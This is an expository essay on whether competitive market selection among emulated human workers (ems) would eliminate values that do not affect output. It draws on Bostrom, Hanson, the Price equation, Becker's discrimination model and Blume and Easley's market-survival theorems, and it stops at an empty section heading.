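# Whether market selection can act on values that do not affect output

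## Emulated workers, market selection and four kinds of value

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular person's brain into software that thinks and behaves as that person would. Nobody has yet done this for a human being, but economists and philosophers have studied what would happen if such copies, which they call emulations, uploads or ems, joined the workforce. A firm could duplicate a good worker about as easily as a file, so some copies would multiply and others would vanish. This is a form of market selection, the change in a population that occurs because some firms, workers or investors grow faster than others. Several writers predict that it would eliminate much of what people care about.

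In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom (2004) described a scenario called "All-Work-And-No-Fun". He argued that much of the meaning of human life comes from enjoying things for their own sake, such as humor, love, games, art, dancing, conversation, friendship and sport. People have the urge to do these things because doing them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but nothing guarantees that it will keep helping. Among workers who can copy themselves, the ones who prosper might be those who give up all of these activities for unbroken drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". They would displace the copies that kept their hobbies, and the world would be much less valuable as a result. These workers could still be conscious, unlike those in a companion scenario, where uploads outsource their mental functions until no conscious being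 remains. Bostrom presented the scenario as a possibility rather than a prediction, to challenge the assumption that evolution, left alone, leads somewhere good.

The scenario works only if play, art and friendship put the workers who have them at a competitive disadvantage. A worker who takes afternoons off to dance is clearly at a disadvantage, but it is much less clear that this is true of a worker who merely likes dancing, or who feels a quiet pleasure while she works.

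### From a scanned brain to a subsistence wage

Bostrom imagined starting from a frozen brain. Technicians would slice it and scan the slices at high resolution. Software would then rebuild a three-dimensional map of the neurons and the strengths of their connections, and a computer would run that map using models of how each element behaves. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if he knows its language. People who copy a brain without understanding it cannot pick out the useful parts, so they get the legal training, the memories, the sense of humor and the taste in music together.

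Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation only if it does so by reproducing the brain's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, a firm that trained a model on a lawyer's old contracts might get little beyond her drafting, whereas an emulation of her would include whatever in her produced the drafting, along with much that played no part in it.

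Human brain emulation is a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues report complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, but no method that records more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, spike by spike. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes synapse-by-synapse mapping of a human brain as far beyond present technical and economic means. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, puts emulation of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish three to eight years away and of the human brain probably a few decades away. Even if ems arrive, they may not find work. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumed that other kinds of artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, which now looks unlikely. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*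 argues that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. If that is right, the em economy remains a thought experiment, but it is still useful because it isolates what selection does to a population of whole human minds.

In that thought experiment, wages fall even if only a handful of workers are willing to be copied. Hanson imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who gets an offer from someone to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start without the original's possessions, spouse or job. It might also start in debt for its own hardware, and would have to earn enough to repay the loan and still find life worth living. If the going rate for her work is high, the lawyer agrees. Her copies accept the same offer, and each new copy lowers the rate a little, until it reaches her reservation wage, the lowest pay at which she would consent to another copy. By then,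 many lawyers who wanted more have lost their work, and her copies make up a large part of the trade.

Hanson argued that two things could stop wages from falling. Capable uploads might decline to make more copies at the going wage, or wages might reach subsistence, the level that just covers the hardware, energy and support an em needs to run. He did not expect the first limit to hold for long. Few people now would accept life at subsistence, but those few would keep copying after everyone else had stopped, and investors would seek them out as the borrowers most likely to repay. He later told Gizmodo that the resulting wage would be the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em brain, plus the cost of training an em for the job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for it. With a million copies, the training cost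 per copy is nearly zero. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a world where almost all wages are within roughly a factor of four of hardware cost, ems work perhaps twelve hours a day, and most of the work is done by "spurs", copies that exist for one short task.

Bostrom also concluded that incomes could fall to subsistence, but he argued from population growth. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population, and uploads could double their numbers in days or less. Even if they colonized space in all directions at the speed of light, their resources would grow only with the square of time, while unchecked copying grows exponentially. Bryan Caplan, an economist who rejects much else in Hanson's picture, accepted the conclusion in a post at Econlib because intelligent machines would be cheap and near-perfect substitutes. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below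 subsistence level* makes a similar case about artificial general intelligence. It adds that technical progress can hold wages up for a time, but that they fall in the long run when progress slows and land and energy become the scarce inputs. This qualification also applies to ems. Governments could also restrict copying, although Hanson thinks this would take strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance.

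### Four kinds of value in one worker

We can't tell from poverty alone which values disappear. We can call Hanson's contract lawyer Ines and consider four things a friend might mention about her.

Suppose a contract drafter cannot stand ambiguous clauses and will rewrite a sentence six times to get rid of one. This value is expressed in her work, since her clients receive different contracts because she holds it. They may pay more for these contracts, or they may tire of waiting.

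Ines would rather hear Bach than silence, and she likes her virtual office to look out on the sea. These are private tastes. They change what she enjoys or buys, but the client would receive the same contract, word for word, if she worked in silence facing a blank wall.

Ines may find reading forty pages of indemnities absorbing or tedious. Her inner experience is what it feels like to be her, as distinct from what she does. It differs from the other items in the list because it is something people value rather than a preference they hold, but it belongs there because its loss is among the things the pessimists fear. A worker's feelings are also easy to misjudge from outside. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), warns readers against asking whether they themselves would be happy working without pause and never seeing their families,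 rather than whether the emulation would be. Behavior will not settle the matter either, because, as Hanson observed, an upload acts like the original brain and so must act just as if it feels.

Finally, Ines wants to spend two hours of every working day playing the cello. This is a leisure preference, a wish to use running time for something other than paid work, and somebody must pay for the hardware while she plays.

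Music appears twice in this list because the kinds classify values by what they do in a given setting, and one love of music can do several things. If Ines listens while she drafts, and this makes her drafting neither better nor worse, her love of music is a private taste. If she asks for the two hours, it is also a leisure preference, and if Bach improves her drafting, it is partly a value expressed in work. Anyone who claims that competition will eliminate "music" therefore has to specify which of these they mean.

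It also has to specify whether the love of music disappears or only the music. Ines can hold a value without ever fulfilling it. Her copies, if they are exact, love the cello as much as she does, and an employer who gives them no free time frustrates that love without removing it. Bostrom allowed for this in his discussion of what he called eudaemonic agents, who keep their consciousness and their hobbyist interests. Some of them might survive a long struggle with more efficient rivals only by keeping those inclinations "perpetually suppressed". Communities of such agents might also cut back on their pleasures in advance because they could see that they would otherwise lose. In both cases, play disappears even though the same agents still want to play. Music would also disappear if copies that care nothing for it took over, but then nobody would be frustrated by its absence.

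### When selection changes the average

Biologists have an exact way to separate these possibilities. George Price published it in 1970 and meant it for selection of every kind, not only the genetic. The exposition by the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, begins from bookkeeping. Let $q_i$ be the share of the population that belongs to type $i$, and let $w_i$ be that type's growth factor, the number of workers that each present worker turns into by the next round. Then the new share is

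$$q_i' = q_i\,\frac{w_i}{\bar w},$$

where $\bar w$ is the average growth factor. A type gains share if it grows faster than average and loses share if it grows more slowly. In continuous time, with $r_i$ for the growth rate, the share changes at the rate $q_i(r_i-\bar r)$, and how fast a type grows in absolute terms drops out of the matter except by comparison with the others.

Now give each type a score $z_i$ for some trait, say 1 for workers who love music and 0 for workers who do not. The average score changes from one round to the next by

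$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

The first term, the covariance, measures selection. It is positive when workers with more of the trait grow faster, negative when they grow more slowly, and zero when growth and the trait have no linear association. The second term covers whatever makes descendants differ from their ancestors, such as copying errors, learning or a change in values. For exact copies whose values don't change, the second term is zero, so any change in the trait's average comes from selection.

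Suppose half the contract lawyers love music. If every lawyer becomes two in each round, the covariance between loving music and growth is zero, and half of them will still love music as long as the copying stays faithful, no matter how poor they get or how fiercely they compete over fees. If instead each music lover becomes 1.98 lawyers on average and each of the others becomes 2, the covariance is −0.005, the average growth factor is 1.99, and the share of music lovers falls from 50% to about 49.75% in one round.

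Faithful copying is a more reasonable assumption for software than for children. Bostrom points out that an upload can check a copy against the original several times before running it, and can hold the rate of random error close to zero. Values may still shift as the copies learn, mature or install new abilities, so as a precaution he suggests appointing a copy of one's earlier self as an overseer with the power to reverse changes that the earlier self would have disliked. But he does not think that exact copying would preserve play and art, because selection, the first term of the equation, needs no mutation if the starting population already varies. Some people alive today would happily give up leisure to multiply, and would do so once scanned.

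A nonzero covariance does not establish that the trait causes the growth. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, stresses that the decomposition only describes change until someone adds causal assumptions. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) lists the possibilities: the trait may raise growth, growth may produce the trait, or a third factor may produce both. The third possibility deserves more attention than usual in an em economy, because the market copies whole people, and perhaps very few of them. Hanson thought that copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all the jobs. If the best contract lawyer among them happens to love Bach, a love of Bach will spread through the profession without improving anyone's work.

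Chance could as easily work against a value that does not affect output. In a second post, at Econlib (2016), Caplan asked why ems would not mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life. His objection can hold even if a rich private life slows nobody down, provided that the hardest workers available for scanning also tend to have the fewest other interests. A harmless taste can then disappear along with the people who happened to have it. "Visible to selection" therefore means something narrower than "correlated with growth". A value is visible only if its holders grow, or spread by copying, at a different rate because they hold it. Accidental correlations depend on who is scanned first, and there is no general reason for them to favor people with few interests outside work.

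### How a small cost compounds

The Price equation covers a single round. As Frank notes, its abstract form does not hold enough information to follow a population through many rounds, so any longer forecast needs a further assumption. The simplest is that a value always costs its holders the same fraction $c$ of their growth factor, so that they end each round at $1-c$ times the size they would otherwise have reached. The average growth factor cancels when one group's share is divided by the other's, and after $n$ rounds the size of the holders relative to their rivals is

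$$R_n=(1-c)^n R_0.$$

If the two groups start out equal, the ratio falls like this:

| Growth lost per round | Ratio after 100 rounds | Ratio after 500 rounds | Rounds until the ratio halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.007 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 693 |
| One part in a million | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | about 693,000 |

The size of a handicap matters as well as its persistence. A 1% handicap nearly wipes out its holders' share in 500 rounds, while a handicap of one part in a million has almost no effect over the same period. Under the formula, any persistent handicap eventually drives its holders' share toward zero, but this may take longer than any period that matters. Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks and guesses that the whole era might last a year or two. If a round is one doubling and takes three weeks, two years contain about 35 rounds, and a 1% handicap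 leaves the ratio at 0.70. If the population instead doubled every day, closer to the pace Bostrom thought possible, two years would contain 730 rounds and the ratio would drop below 0.001.

The quantity $c$ measures lost growth, which need not equal lost output. In Hanson's market for contract lawyers, an investor who can order any number of copies of the cheapest good lawyer has little reason to order the second cheapest. A taste that raised Ines's reservation wage by 1% might therefore eliminate most of her new copies. If jobs differ slightly or clients want variety, the same 1% might have almost no effect. Estimating $c$ therefore requires knowing both how much time she spends at the cello and how sharply the market responds to it.

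### Two ways to lose

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which one kind of agent can be outcompeted. In the first, its rivals gradually acquire its resources until it has none left and dies out. In the second, it survives, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but its share of the population and of the wealth keeps shrinking. The music lovers in the example above are outcompeted only in the second sense, since their numbers nearly double in every round.

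Whether a group with a handicap shrinks in absolute numbers depends on whether there is room to grow. If the supply of hardware stops expanding, the dominant type merely replaces itself, with a growth factor of 1, and a group with a 1% handicap has a growth factor of 0.99. A group of a million would fall to one member after roughly 1,375 rounds. Owners of property are better placed than workers, because someone who holds her own hardware and investments can decline to compete. Hanson told readers who did not want to be heavily copied to get used to the idea of leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". Bostrom doubted that such people could keep their property forever against stronger neighbors. He counted the outcome as a disaster even if they did, because the resources that went to the drudges could have supported lives worth living. This second judgment is about lost opportunity and does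 not depend on any music lover coming to harm.

Both outcomes can fall under what Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future might still turn out well. His historical example is the spread of agriculture. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone ended up farming, although probably few would have voted for it. Assadi names three things that could prevent a repeat: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage so large that a community can ignore its competitors.

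In an example directly relevant to Ines, he suggests that digital minds that copy and modify themselves might lose goals that no longer serve any purpose, much as whales lost their feet. Under the Price equation, such a goal can fade from a population because keeping it slows growth, because it happens to occur alongside something else that slows growth, or because copying and later modification erode it. None of these applies to a love of Bach that does not slow growth, in a worker whose copies are exact and whose rivals are no better at law.

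## Which preferences economic theory says a competitive market can act on

The Price equation takes growth rates as given, so it cannot be used to determine which preferences reduce their holders' growth. That requires a theory that starts from what people want and predicts who prospers. Economists began to build one in the mid-twentieth century, during a dispute about firms. Critics said that managers lacked the information and tools to maximize profit as textbooks assumed. Defenders replied that this hardly mattered, because competition would keep the firms that behaved most like profit maximizers, whatever their managers intended.

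### Conduct and motive

Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) leaves motives out almost entirely. It argues that "maximize profit" is not a usable instruction in an uncertain world, because each action has a range of possible outcomes and a manager cannot choose which of them will occur. Firms that actually make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, regardless of whether the profit came from careful reasoning, imitation or luck.

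He illustrated this with thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, and an observer might call them farsighted, although none of them knew where the gas was. If the gas supplies move to a different road, the pattern of traffic changes without any traveler changing route.

Alchian's standard was relative, as in a race, where the fastest runner present wins even if everyone is loafing. Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953, in a passage that Blume and Easley quote in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). He wrote that a business prospers when its behavior happens to be consistent with the rational and informed maximization of returns, and otherwise tends to lose resources. Economists could therefore treat firms as if they maximized returns, without believing that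 anyone in the firm did the calculations.

Both versions concern what firms do. Suppose two people make furniture. One wants to be rich, and the other loves wood and finds money a nuisance. If they buy the same timber, charge the same prices and reinvest the same amount, competition cannot favor either of them. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, compare this to biology, where selection works on the traits an organism expresses rather than on its full genetic description. Preferences matter for selection only through the behavior they produce. This kind of selection therefore cannot act on Ines's love of Bach, or on whatever it feels like to be her while she drafts a contract, unless they change what she does.

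The woodworker's tastes could still affect his firm through the money he takes out of it. If he spends a tenth of his earnings on violins and his rival spends a tenth on a boat, the two firms can grow at the same rate. If he spends a fifth on violins, his firm has less to invest. Competition among firms that finance their own growth responds to how much the owners withdraw, but not to what they buy.

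Alchian also described how successful conduct spreads through imitation, which plays the role that heredity plays in biology. Managers copy whatever successful firms have in common, but they can't observe motives and often can't tell which practices produced the success. A harmless habit could therefore spread through an industry because a successful firm happened to have it, just as a love of Bach could spread if a gifted lawyer who had it were copied.

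Long survival is poor evidence that a firm's habits helped it. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Someone who studied those pairs would probably find an explanation for why they lasted, but it would be wrong, because they lasted by chance.

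### What the argument needs

Friedman had allowed business behavior to have any cause, including chance. In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, Sidney Winter (1964) objected that selection cannot work unless behavior persists. A firm that happens to pick the right price on Monday earns extra money, but if it also picks Tuesday's price at random, the money does not help spread Monday's policy. A routine has to last from one period to the next, and the firms that profit from a good routine have to expand while still following it, which a profitable owner who prefers a quiet life may never do.

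Ems would meet the first condition better than firms do, because a faithful copy keeps the original's habits. Whether they would meet the second depends on who is willing to be copied.

Winter went on to build models in which the conditions hold. In the version he developed with Richard Nelson, as Blume and Easley describe it, prices are fixed, every firm has access to the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. Profit maximizers then grow fastest and eventually dominate. But Nelson and Winter noticed that the most profitable rule can change with market conditions. When one type of firm expands, it changes those conditions by raising the price of what it buys and lowering the price of what it sells, which can give another type the advantage. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that this process may never settle down, and that inefficient firms can even drive out efficient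 ones.

Profit also may not be the right measure of fitness. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms that maximize the expected value of the dividends they pay their owners. Such a firm keeps only a limited reserve, and a run of bad luck eventually exhausts it. Firms that keep larger reserves have some chance of lasting forever, so an owner who cares a little less about dividends can have a firm that survives longer.

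Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994) returned to Winter's attempt to specify when selection would favor maximizers. Winter himself, in *Competition and Selection* (1987), criticized standard theory because such theorems need strong assumptions. His objections weaken the pessimists' case about ems. If selection among firms is this unreliable, some values that reduce output may persist too. The objections give no reason to think that selection endangers a value that does not make behavior less productive.

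### An employer who pays for a prejudice

The furniture makers behaved identically. Gary Becker's 1957 book *The Economics of Discrimination* deals with an owner whose taste does change what he does. There are two groups of workers, A and B, who are equally productive. The employer dislikes hiring members of group B, and a number $d$ measures how much. When the market wage for group B is $w_B$, he pays $w_B$ but makes his decisions as if the cost were

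$$w_B(1+d).$$

If $d$ is 0.1, he treats a group B wage of $20 an hour as $22. He therefore hires from group B only if $w_B(1+d)$ is below $w_A$, the wage of group A. When he does hire from group B, he hires too few workers. An unprejudiced employer hires until the last worker adds output worth $w_B$, but the prejudiced one stops when the last worker adds output worth $w_B(1+d)$, so he turns away people who would have earned him money.

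To see how much this costs, suppose that group A earns $24 an hour, group B earns $20, and when $L$ people are employed, one more adds $40-L$ dollars an hour to output. An unprejudiced owner hires 20 members of group B and makes $200 an hour before fixed costs. An owner with a distaste of 10% treats the $20 wage as $22, so he hires 18 members of group B and makes $198. An owner with a distaste of 30% treats it as $26, so he instead hires 16 members of group A at $24 and makes $128.

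The distaste tripled, but the loss rose from $2 to $72. The mildly prejudiced owner loses very little because the two workers he turned away were barely worth their wages. The strongly prejudiced owner pays an extra $4 an hour for every person he employs. The loss jumps at a distaste of 20%, because above that level group B seems more expensive to the owner than group A actually is. So the strength of a preference can be a poor guide to how much money it loses, since a preference may cost almost nothing until it switches a decision from one option to another.

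Rivals without the prejudice have higher profits to invest and can undercut the prejudiced firms. As they expand, they hire more members of group B and bid up the group's wages. This is why people often cite Becker's model as showing that competition gradually eliminates discrimination. But the unprejudiced firms' advantage depends on the wage gap, and their hiring closes it. Once both groups earn the same, a prejudiced owner can hire only from group A and pay no more than anyone else does. Competition has then removed the wage gap and may have shrunk the prejudiced firms, but the owners who remain are as prejudiced as before and no longer lose profit by acting on it.

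### An owner who pays for a favorite

Matthew Goldberg changed a sign in this model in his 1982 paper *Discrimination, Nepotism, and Long-Run Wage Differentials*. His owner enjoys employing group A, who might be relatives or people from his home town, rather than disliking group B. He therefore acts as if group A's wage were lower than it is. At a 25% discount, he treats $24 as $18, hires 22 members of group A and makes $110 an hour in money, which is even less than the strongly prejudiced owner makes. Both owners employ only group A, so an outsider might not be able to tell their hiring policies apart.

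| Owner | Hires | Money profit per hour | Value to the owner per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20 from group B | $200 | $200 |
| 10% distaste for group B | 18 from group B | $198 | $162 |
| 30% distaste for group B | 16 from group A | $128 | $128 |
| 25% fondness for group A | 22 from group A | $110 | $242 |

The last column adds the pleasure an owner gets from his workforce, or subtracts the displeasure, which explains why some owners have reason to sell and others do not. A neutral investor could make $200 an hour from any of these firms. An owner with a distaste gets less than that from his firm, even after counting his feelings, so there is a price at which both he and the investor gain from a sale. The owner who enjoys employing group A gets the equivalent of $242 an hour and will turn the investor down, because he values that enjoyment more than the $90 an hour he gives up for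 it.

The same reasoning applies without takeovers. If new firms can enter freely, competition drives a neutral owner's return down to what he could earn elsewhere. A prejudiced owner who bears a cost for his distaste does worse and has reason to leave. Goldberg's owner stays even though he could earn a higher money return elsewhere, so a wage gap can last.

Goldberg's owner can stay in business and still fall behind. If the neutral owner reinvests half of his profit, he puts $100 an hour into growth. To match him, Goldberg's owner would have to reinvest $100 out of $110 and live on the rest. If he won't, he keeps his firm while its share of the industry shrinks, which is losing in the second of Bostrom's two senses. He can survive only because he has a return to give up, and a worker whose wage just covers her hardware has none. The model gives only the direction of the effect, so it would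 take data to show how quickly real firms lose ground because of such tastes.

### Patience, beliefs and attitudes to risk

Goldberg's owner could keep pace with his rival only by spending less on himself. People's willingness to put off spending depends on their patience. Economists represent patience by a discount factor, which is the weight a person gives to next period's benefits relative to this period's. Blume and Easley (2006) proved in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that under certain conditions only patience and the accuracy of people's beliefs determine who lasts in the market.

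Their economy has a finite number of traders who live forever. Each receives income over time in a single consumption good. Total income may vary but is bounded, meaning it always stays between two fixed positive limits. Markets are complete, so for any future state of the world, traders can buy a claim that pays out only in that state. Trader $i$ has a discount factor $\beta_i$ and assigns probability $p_{i,t}$ to the sequence of events that has occurred by date $t$. She gets utility $u_i(c)$ from consuming $c$. An extra unit is worth less to her the more she already consumes, and its value grows without limit as her consumption approaches zero.

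With complete markets, trade continues until nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Economists call such an outcome Pareto optimal. Any Pareto optimal outcome also maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utility, with some fixed weight $\lambda_i$ for each trader. If an extra unit of the good added more to this sum in one trader's hands than in another's, moving it would raise the sum. So at the maximum, for any two traders $i$ and $j$,

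$$\lambda_i\,\beta_i^{\,t}\,p_{i,t}\,u_i'(c_{i,t})=\lambda_j\,\beta_j^{\,t}\,p_{j,t}\,u_j'(c_{j,t}),$$

where $u'$ is marginal utility, the value of a little more consumption. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{u_i'(c_{i,t})}{u_j'(c_{j,t})}=\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_i}\left(\frac{\beta_j}{\beta_i}\right)^{t}\frac{p_{j,t}}{p_{i,t}}.$$

Suppose the two traders have the same beliefs and $j$ is more patient. Then the last fraction is 1 and the right-hand side grows without limit over time, so the left-hand side must too. Its denominator cannot shrink to zero, because $j$ can never consume more than the bounded total. So the numerator must grow without limit, which happens only if $i$'s consumption goes to zero.

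The argument does not depend on the exact shape of the traders' utility functions. If two traders have the same patience and beliefs, the ratio of their marginal utilities stays constant and both survive, however much their attitudes to risk differ.

Logarithmic utility makes the numbers easy, because marginal utility is then $1/c$. Let both traders have correct beliefs and start with equal consumption, and let their discount factors be 0.98 and 0.99. The consumption of the less patient trader relative to the other's is

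$$\frac{c_{i,t}}{c_{j,t}}=\left(\frac{0.98}{0.99}\right)^{t},$$

which is about 0.36 after 100 periods and 0.006 after 500.

Attitudes to risk do affect how long this takes. Economists commonly measure them with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, $\gamma$, which equals 1 for logarithmic utility and is higher for more cautious people. If both traders have the same $\gamma$, the ratio above is raised to the power $1/\gamma$. With a $\gamma$ of 5, the less patient trader still has 36% of the other's consumption after 500 periods. The theorem describes the limit, and an em era of a few dozen periods might end long before consumption came close to it.

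For traders who disagree, Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index. In the simplest case the same random process generates the state of the world in each period, and state $s$ occurs with true probability $\rho_s$. If trader $i$ believes the probability is $\rho_{i,s}$, her index is

$$s_i=\log\beta_i-\sum_s\rho_s\log\frac{\rho_s}{\rho_{i,s}}.$$

The sum is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to the trader's beliefs, which is zero if she is right and positive if she is wrong. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the economy vanishes. When several traders share the highest index, some of them may not survive either.

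In a market for bets on a fair coin, a trader with a discount factor of 0.99 who thinks heads has a 55% chance has an index of about −0.015. She outlasts a trader who knows the coin is fair but has a discount factor of 0.98, and so an index of −0.020. If she thought heads had a 60% chance, her index would be about −0.030 and she would lose. A trader who is modestly wrong can therefore survive if she is patient enough, and can drive out a trader with a more accurate belief.

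The traders who "vanish" are still alive and still receive their income, but they have already sold their claims to it in exchange for consuming more in the early periods, which they preferred. This is very different from a firm going bankrupt or an employer deleting a copy.

According to the theorem, courage and caution make no difference to how an investor fares in such a market in the long run. Patience does matter, but people can be patient for the sake of almost any long-term goal. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has built an argument about the far future on this point.

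### Where the theorem fails

Complete markets are a demanding assumption, since they require a way to insure against, or bet on, every event. Blume and Easley found that the shape of people's utility functions can matter again when markets are incomplete. One reason is that a well-informed trader may save too little to survive in the market. If overly optimistic traders bid up the price of an asset, she may sensibly decide that saving is a bad deal at that price and spend her money instead.

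Market selection also depends on traders being able to bet against each other's mistakes. Coury and Sciubba (2006), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, constructed economies in which a trader who is wrong and less patient survives and keeps affecting prices, because the available securities do not let anyone bet against her error. Beker and Chattopadhyay (2009), in *Consumption Dynamics in General Equilibrium*, gave an example with one asset and two traders, both with correct beliefs. One trader has logarithmic utility and receives all her wealth at the start, while the other has a different utility function and an uncertain income that never stops. The first can vanish with certainty even though she is slightly more patient. Human workers can insure very little of their future earnings, and it isn't obvious that ems could insure much more.

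Growth matters as well. If total consumption grows at a steady rate $g$ instead of staying bounded, and everyone has constant relative risk aversion, the index that Blume and Easley derive can be written as

$$\log\beta_i-\sum_s\rho_s\log\frac{\rho_s}{\rho_{i,s}}+(1-\gamma_i)\,g.$$

The new term has little to do with risk, since it appears even when the future is certain. A person with a high $\gamma$ dislikes uneven consumption over time. If she expects to be much richer later, she wants to spend some of that wealth now, so she saves less and falls behind in wealth.

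In an economy like the one Hanson predicts, this term could outweigh small differences in patience. If one period is the time the economy takes to double, $g$ is about 0.69. A trader with a discount factor of 0.98 and a $\gamma$ of 1 then has an index of −0.020, while one with a discount factor of 0.99 and a $\gamma$ of 1.02 has an index of −0.024. The less patient trader wins because of a difference in $\gamma$ too small for any survey to detect. No economy can keep doubling forever, though, and the original theorem becomes relevant again if growth stops.

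The remaining failure arises when a restriction on preferences is relaxed. In the standard theory, $\gamma$ measures both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Epstein-Zin preferences allow the two to differ. Dindo (2019), in *Survival in Speculative Markets*, showed that with such preferences the trader with correct beliefs may vanish even when markets are complete. For example, a very risk-averse investor holds too few risky assets for her wealth to grow as fast as possible. If she is also too optimistic, she holds more of them, and may end up closer to the fastest-growing portfolio than an equally cautious investor with correct beliefs. In other examples, both traders survive indefinitely, or the winner depends on early events.

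All of these failures add to the list of preferences that a market can act on. Risk aversion, optimism and a dislike of uneven consumption matter because they change how much people save or what they invest in. A preference that changed neither would still make no difference. Blume and Easley describe an example from Scott Condie's work on ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones. Two traders have safe incomes in an economy that faces no risk as a whole. One of them knows the true odds. The other is averse to ambiguity and considers a range of odds that includes the true ones. Neither has any reason to trade, so the ambiguity-averse trader keeps her income despite her aversion. If the economy as a whole does face risk, she can lose everything, because she then either refuses a risk that pays well or invests as if her beliefs were wrong.

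### From traders to emulated workers

The basic version of the theorem has only one good, so it cannot represent Ines's love of the cello. *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets* (Blume 2011) presents a model with many goods, in which capitalists own firms and each firm follows its own rule for choosing what to produce. Whether a capitalist lasts depends on how her discount factor multiplied by the return on her investment compares with the same figure for her rivals. Her tastes in goods do not enter this comparison separately. They can matter indirectly, because if enough people want recordings of Bach, firms that make them will earn more. But that helps the owners of those firms whether or not they like Bach.

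In this model, a value that lowers its holders' returns can persist if they are also more patient. Suppose that an owner's hiring rule reduces her return from 5% to 4%, and that her discount factor is 0.98. Her rival earns 5% and has a discount factor of 0.97. Multiplying the discount factor by one plus the return gives 1.0192 for her and 1.0185 for him, so in the long run he vanishes from the market. Nothing in the theory suggests, however, that people who hold such values are usually more patient.

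These results are harder to extend to workers who must find a job to stay running. In the theorem, traders' income comes from outside and no preference can reduce it, so a trader who hates drafting indemnity clauses receives as much as anyone else. Ines's income depends on whether someone hires her, and therefore on her reservation wage, which her tastes may raise. The traders also don't choose their hours. An em has to pay for her hardware, so an economist couldn't capture her choice of hours just by adding leisure as another good and giving everyone a fixed amount of free time to divide between work and leisure.

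Copying creates a different problem, because the theorem assumes a fixed number of traders. Blume and Easley measure success by consumption, whereas the Price equation, as applied to ems, counts individuals, and the two measures can favor different people. In an em economy, patience might concentrate wealth in a few owners, while most workers are copies of other people who were more willing to be copied. For example, a patient investor who never allowed herself to be copied could end up owning the hardware that runs a million contract lawyers.

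## Distant goals that leave present conduct unchanged

An investor's fortune grows at the same rate whether she is saving to endow an orchestra that will play for a million years or to own every computer on Earth. In *Why might the future be good?*, Paul Christiano (2013) used this point against people who expect a future of "cutthroat competition and vanishing empathy". He argued that competition rewards patience but otherwise has little effect on what people ultimately want.

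### Why an altruist would gather resources first

Christiano compares someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people to someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. The altruist can foresee that she could lose if she were busy making people happy while he expanded. She therefore gathers resources too, or joins with others to stop him, and postpones creating happy people until her share is secure. As long as both of them are focused on surviving, accumulating resources and defending themselves, their conduct doesn't differ in a way that selection can act on.

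A person who cares only about the near term behaves differently, because she spends what she has. Christiano gives examples from finance, demographics and politics. Patient investors accumulate more, as Blume and Easley proved for traders with equally accurate beliefs. People who care about the future may have more children as a way to influence it. Citizens who care about government a century from now will use their influence to shape it rather than to win victories this year. If selection is efficient, the people with the most influence over the world in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then. Christiano considered this "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future".

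Concluding that patient people will also be kind requires a further argument. Christiano guessed that people's long-term preferences resemble their stated moral views, and that a bargain among those views would be perhaps ten times worse than his own ideal, but probably not a thousand times worse. He acknowledged that he was judging mostly from academics and intellectuals. He also expected most preferences about one's own fate to die out, but selfish people can be patient too. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the examples of someone who wants 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, and someone who wants to own galaxies as collector's items. Either of them could save as much as an altruist.

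Christiano also conceded that he saw no particular reason why productive minds should be happy, which matters a great deal for ems. Without coordination or deliberate effort, the future might contain automation that experiences nothing, or minds that crave survival and feel no joy. His optimism was about what altruists would eventually do with their resources, and he thought they would create most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1% of it. That eventual spending does not help Ines while she is drafting contracts. Her employer could be saving to build a paradise and still run her for twelve hours a day, with no time for the cello.

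### Why history looks different

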